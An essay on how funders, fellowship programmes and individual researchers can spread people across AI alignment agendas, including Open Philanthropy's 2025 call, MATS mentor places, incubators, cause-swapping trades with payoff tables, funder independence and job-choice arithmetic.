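A funder can steer researchers without giving orders, as Open Philanthropy did in its 2025 call. It listed 21 research areas, marked eight as favourites and set a high bar for three others. It encouraged applicants considering more than one area to avoid those three and ideally to choose a favourite. This advice was for people who could happily work on several topics, and by Myers's reasoning, moving them sacrifices the least. Open Philanthropy also encouraged work outside the crowded part of interpretability by requesting new ways to find the concepts a model represents, with a focus on going beyond sparse autoencoders.

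The British government's AI Security Institute plans to restate alignment problems for specialists from other disciplines through its Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 with about £15 million. Myers's results support this plan. If a complexity theorist can work on alignment by proving the kind of theorem they already prove, the funder does not have to pay them to change direction. But the restated problem may be easier to work on because it leaves out what made the original important.

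Calls can also reduce crowding among people already in the field. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, point out that nobody owns an open problem, so too many people may rush into a promising area. They suggest three ways grants might help. A large grant can draw people to a quieter area. If the work needs expensive equipment, the number of grants limits how many people can do it. And other researchers may work on something else once they see that a grant holder has the means to carry out a project.

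These effects would vary in strength across alignment agendas. A limit on grants could restrict experiments that need a lot of computing power, but it would not stop anyone from doing theory in their spare time. Announcing awards could help on every agenda, because a list of funded projects shows what people will be working on for the next year or two. It would be more reliable than a list of intentions because the projects already have funding.

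A popular call for proposals can cause the crowding it was meant to prevent. Carnehl and colleagues describe large grants as a way of creating "hot" areas, which can then become crowded. They cite evidence from structural biology that projects with more potential attract more competition, finish sooner and are of lower quality. A funder can reduce this risk by announcing in advance roughly how many projects it will support in each area. Applicants could then see that a fifteenth proposal on a popular topic had worse prospects than a second on another.

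Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew well. Two of the three areas with a high bar were conceptual work on AI risk and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, which are hard for anyone to evaluate. A high bar keeps a funder from paying for a lot of confused work. But Carnehl and colleagues discuss a model in which ordinary grants make researchers somewhat more adventurous but cannot get them to attempt very novel questions. For those, a funder may need a prize or a dedicated call for proposals. If most alignment funders are as cautious about new approaches as Open Philanthropy was, few people will develop them, even if everyone agrees the field should have more of them.

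### Places on fellowship programmes

Fellowship programmes influence people when they are easiest to redirect. The programmes also produce a good deal of the field's research. By one count, MATS led 48 of the safety papers at three major machine learning conferences, more than any other organisation.

Programme staff have the most control when they choose mentors, because each mentor brings an agenda. MATS turns away many prospective mentors, so it could choose a more varied group and still have enough. Its cut in interpretability's share is the clearest case of a programme using places to correct crowding, but MATS intended those places for other large or growing areas. Limiting the biggest agenda does not help an agenda with three researchers unless the programme also reserves places for small agendas.

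Reserved places could have a lasting effect, because some trainees become mentors. If each of the 10 theory mentors in the earlier example took three trainees a year instead of two, the number of theory mentors would grow by 30% a year rather than 20%. There would be 37 instead of 25 after five years, and 138 instead of 62 after ten.

A programme that reserved places for theorists would have to accept weaker applicants if few good ones wanted to do theory. That may be worth doing. If the next theorist would add three times as much as the next interpretability researcher, a reserved place does more good as long as the person who fills it is more than a third as productive as the person turned away. But the programme would also have to decide which small agendas deserve places, and some are small because they are bad. It could reserve places for a limited time, say three cohorts, and then check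 whether the fellows had produced anything that people outside the agenda could use.

A reserved place is also little help to a fellow who cannot find a job afterwards. The three people on the learning-theoretic agenda might supervise two fellows well but have no money to hire either. It would make sense for a programme and a funder to plan together, so that a few fellows on each small agenda could count on another year or two of pay.

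### Programmes designed to produce variety

Reserving places helps agendas that already exist. In 2022, Adam Shimi ran an incubator called Refine at Conjecture, an AI company in London, to help people start new agendas. It paid participants for three months while they looked for an unusual conceptual approach to alignment, developed it and sought funding to continue.

Refine removed one cause of clustering by not requiring participants to fit into a mentor's agenda. Another cause remained, because after three months they still had to persuade ordinary funders, who find unusual ideas hard to judge. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model in which a funder who wants people to take risks has to tolerate early failure, for instance by giving longer grants, and reward long-run success. They also cite survey evidence from US professors that longer grants encourage riskier projects only among researchers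 with secure jobs, and someone leaving a three-month incubator has neither a long grant nor a secure job.

Other programmes seek people with varied backgrounds. PIBBSS, for example, brings researchers from fields such as biology, economics and philosophy into AI safety. The 2023 review described the new kinds of people contributing to alignment as a welcome development and named PIBBSS as one source of them. That favourable impression is little evidence of whether these people end up pursuing different agendas, though. A biologist who spends a summer with interpretability researchers may become another interpretability researcher. To preserve newcomers' differences, a programme might keep them apart from the main field for a while, as Zollman's simulations would suggest, or let them work in groups with others from their discipline.

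AE Studio starts with ideas instead of people. It looks for promising approaches that others have overlooked, works with theorists who need engineers, and builds prototypes. This could test many small agendas with few resources, provided researchers can learn something about an idea from a prototype built on today's models, which they probably couldn't for much of agent foundations.

### Trading places

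People with different priorities could also help each other by swapping causes. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* describes two hypothetical effective altruists, Allison and Bettina. Allison thinks animal suffering is the most important problem, but she has a PhD in machine learning and a background in policy. Bettina thinks AI is more important, but she is an economist who used to campaign for farm animals. Each is poorly suited to work on her own priority, but if they swap, each gets a better-qualified person working on the problem she cares about most.

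Researchers could make the same trade between alignment agendas. In a made-up example, Allison can produce 3 units of interpretability or 1 of theory, and Bettina can produce 1 of interpretability or 3 of theory. Allison thinks a unit of theory is worth four times as much as a unit of interpretability, and Bettina thinks the reverse. The table shows how much good each would think they had done together, with Allison's figure first.

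| | Bettina does theory | Bettina does interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Allison does interpretability | 15, 15 | 4, 16 |
| Allison does theory | 16, 4 | 5, 5 |

By both their standards, the trade triples the good they do, from 5 to 15. But each would do slightly better by her own standards if she went back to her preferred agenda while the other kept to the deal. If each expects the other to do this, they end up at 5. The post suggests that the effective altruism community may be stuck in a situation like this, where people don't take jobs outside their preferred area because they know nobody else does.

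A trade is worth arranging only when people disagree strongly. If Allison thought theory was worth only twice as much as interpretability, she would already prefer to do interpretability, where she is three times as productive. The people who could gain from trading are therefore the most reluctant to do the work the other person favors, which makes the problem of motivation worse.

The post's author, who isn't naturally drawn to work on animal suffering, thinks people can change what motivates them, for example by watching videos of factory farms. A commenter who had worked in public health was less hopeful. They found the work valuable in itself but struggled with motivation because they thought other problems mattered more. Another commenter thought this would be a bigger obstacle for researchers than for operations staff, because a researcher's job may include testing and improving the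 beliefs that the trade requires them to set aside.

Both problems should be smaller within alignment. The first commenter was working on biological risks despite considering AI more dangerous. They thought trades were easier within a broad area, where people are still doing something they consider very good. Allison may think interpretability is worth a quarter as much as theory and still be glad to see it succeed. But if she thinks it mainly helps companies build more powerful models, she is unlikely to keep working on it for long.

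Trust is harder to fix, because a person who has spent five years on someone else's priority may not be able to return to their own if the partner quits. One commenter noted that this is especially bad when one partner has learned a widely useful skill, such as operations, and the other has specialised. The difficulty of switching back can also keep both partners in a trade. In the table, breaking the deal gains either partner only 1 unit, so neither has a reason to leave if retraining would lose them more than that. The commenter therefore recommends trades in which withdrawing would be about equally hard for both partners.

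Finding a partner is also difficult, because the two people need opposite priorities, opposite skills and roughly equal ability. The post therefore suggests that a donor could replace the second person. If Allison agreed to do interpretability, someone who wanted more of it could donate to theory. But readers asked what would happen to her if the donor lost interest, or what would keep her in the job after a single payment. One reader proposed that she ask her employer for a higher salary and donate the difference herself.

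Some people shouldn't trade. One commenter objected that if Allison and Bettina shared the same values and had the facts right, each could simply do whatever added most at the margin. Another suggested that they argue about priorities first, because one might persuade the other. A third warned against switching alone in the hope that others would reciprocate, because each person who joins a popular area also makes it look more important.

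### One coordinator or several

A coordinator who knew about every researcher, opening and agenda could in principle allocate researchers better than they would by choosing separately, but nobody has that information. A coordinator's mistakes would also affect everyone at once, whereas the mistakes researchers make when choosing separately partly cancel out.

Alignment already has one funder much larger than the rest. Among safety papers from the three conferences, 120 credit Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in their acknowledgments, 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most credited philanthropic funder, and 8 credit the Future of Life Institute. Coefficient Giving also paid for Arb Research's 2025 map, so the same organisation supports both the research and the best public source on where more is needed.

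The 120 papers are only about 5% of the safety papers whose full text was available, so they do not show that one foundation directs the field. Most of the other papers come from academics and companies with other sources of money. Google DeepMind alone had at least one author on 107. The foundation has much more influence over nonprofits, independent researchers and agendas that neither companies nor universities will pay for. Whether there is a job for someone who wants to work on agent foundations could depend on the foundation's judgement.

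The case for several funders depends on the effects of their mistakes. Suppose each funder has a 30% chance of approving a good but unusual proposal and a 10% chance of approving a bad one, and applicants can try each funder separately.

| Independent funders | Good proposals funded | Bad proposals funded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 51% | 19% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% |

With five funders, most good proposals are funded, but so are many bad ones. If the field receives equal numbers of each, the share of funded projects that are good falls from 75% to 67%, and the total cost roughly triples. This trade-off is reasonable if bad projects only waste small grants and a few good ones are very valuable. But if bad projects can do serious harm, for instance by helping companies build dangerous systems faster, a single cautious funder may be better.

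The advantage also disappears if the funders aren't really independent. Five foundations that ask the same three advisers would accept and reject the same proposals. A large funder that wants to reduce its own influence could give part of its budget to grantmakers who disagree with it and let them spend it without its approval.

Members of the US Congress regularly ask the NIH for research on particular topics, and lobbying by patient groups influences which topics they choose. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for work on the virus. An NIH call for proposals included a Zika vaccine, but it covered a broad range of dangerous bacteria and viruses, because NIH staff rarely limit a call to a single topic. Myers thinks this habit weakens political influence. It would also make a call less useful for rescuing one small alignment agenda.

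Better information can help coordinate researchers' choices without giving anyone the power to direct them. Funders could publish how many projects they expect to support on each topic, and fellowship programmes could publish applications for each track while people can still change their minds. Newcomers who saw that AI control had fewer applicants per place than interpretability might adjust without being told to. But information works badly when everyone interprets it the same way and reacts at the same time. It also cannot create a job on an agenda that nobody funds, so for agendas with only a few people, someone has to decide to pay for the next position.

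### What one person can do

The graduate can act without waiting for any of this. 80,000 Hours suggests asking hiring managers three things: how much good the graduate would do in the job, how much the other candidates would do in it, and what those candidates would do if they weren't hired. Dollar figures make the answers easier to compare. A manager can answer the surveys' donation question about the graduate, then about the next-best candidate.

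Suppose the interpretability team values the graduate's work at $300,000 a year and the runner-up's at $250,000. The learning-theoretic team values the graduate's work at $150,000 and has no other candidate. The graduate would add only $50,000 over the runner-up in interpretability, so the theory job looks better by $100,000. But if the runner-up, when not hired for interpretability, would fill an otherwise empty evaluations job and do work worth $200,000, the graduate should take the interpretability job. Together they would then produce $500,000, compared with $400,000 if the graduate did theory and the runner-up did interpretability. The third question is so important because the answer depends on whether the runner-up's alternative is worth more than $100,000.

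Two managers' figures are not directly comparable, because each is likely to value their own team's work highly. 80,000 Hours recommends adjusting for how much an organisation achieves with each dollar, but people who disagree about which agenda is worth more will also disagree about that adjustment. Managers may also not know what their other candidates are planning, but they can usually say whether they would leave the position empty and whether they would find the money to hire two good people. The graduate could also ask the interpretability team to pass on their contact details to the runner-up, who may also want to compare plans.

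These conversations can prevent mistakes. Todd had seen someone turn down a job because they assumed they were replaceable, and the organisation then had to fill it with someone from a similarly important job. If the graduate declines one of the offers, they should do so early, while the team can still hire someone else, and recommend anyone they know who would suit the job. People who leave an agenda can help newcomers by publishing their reasons, including which approaches failed.
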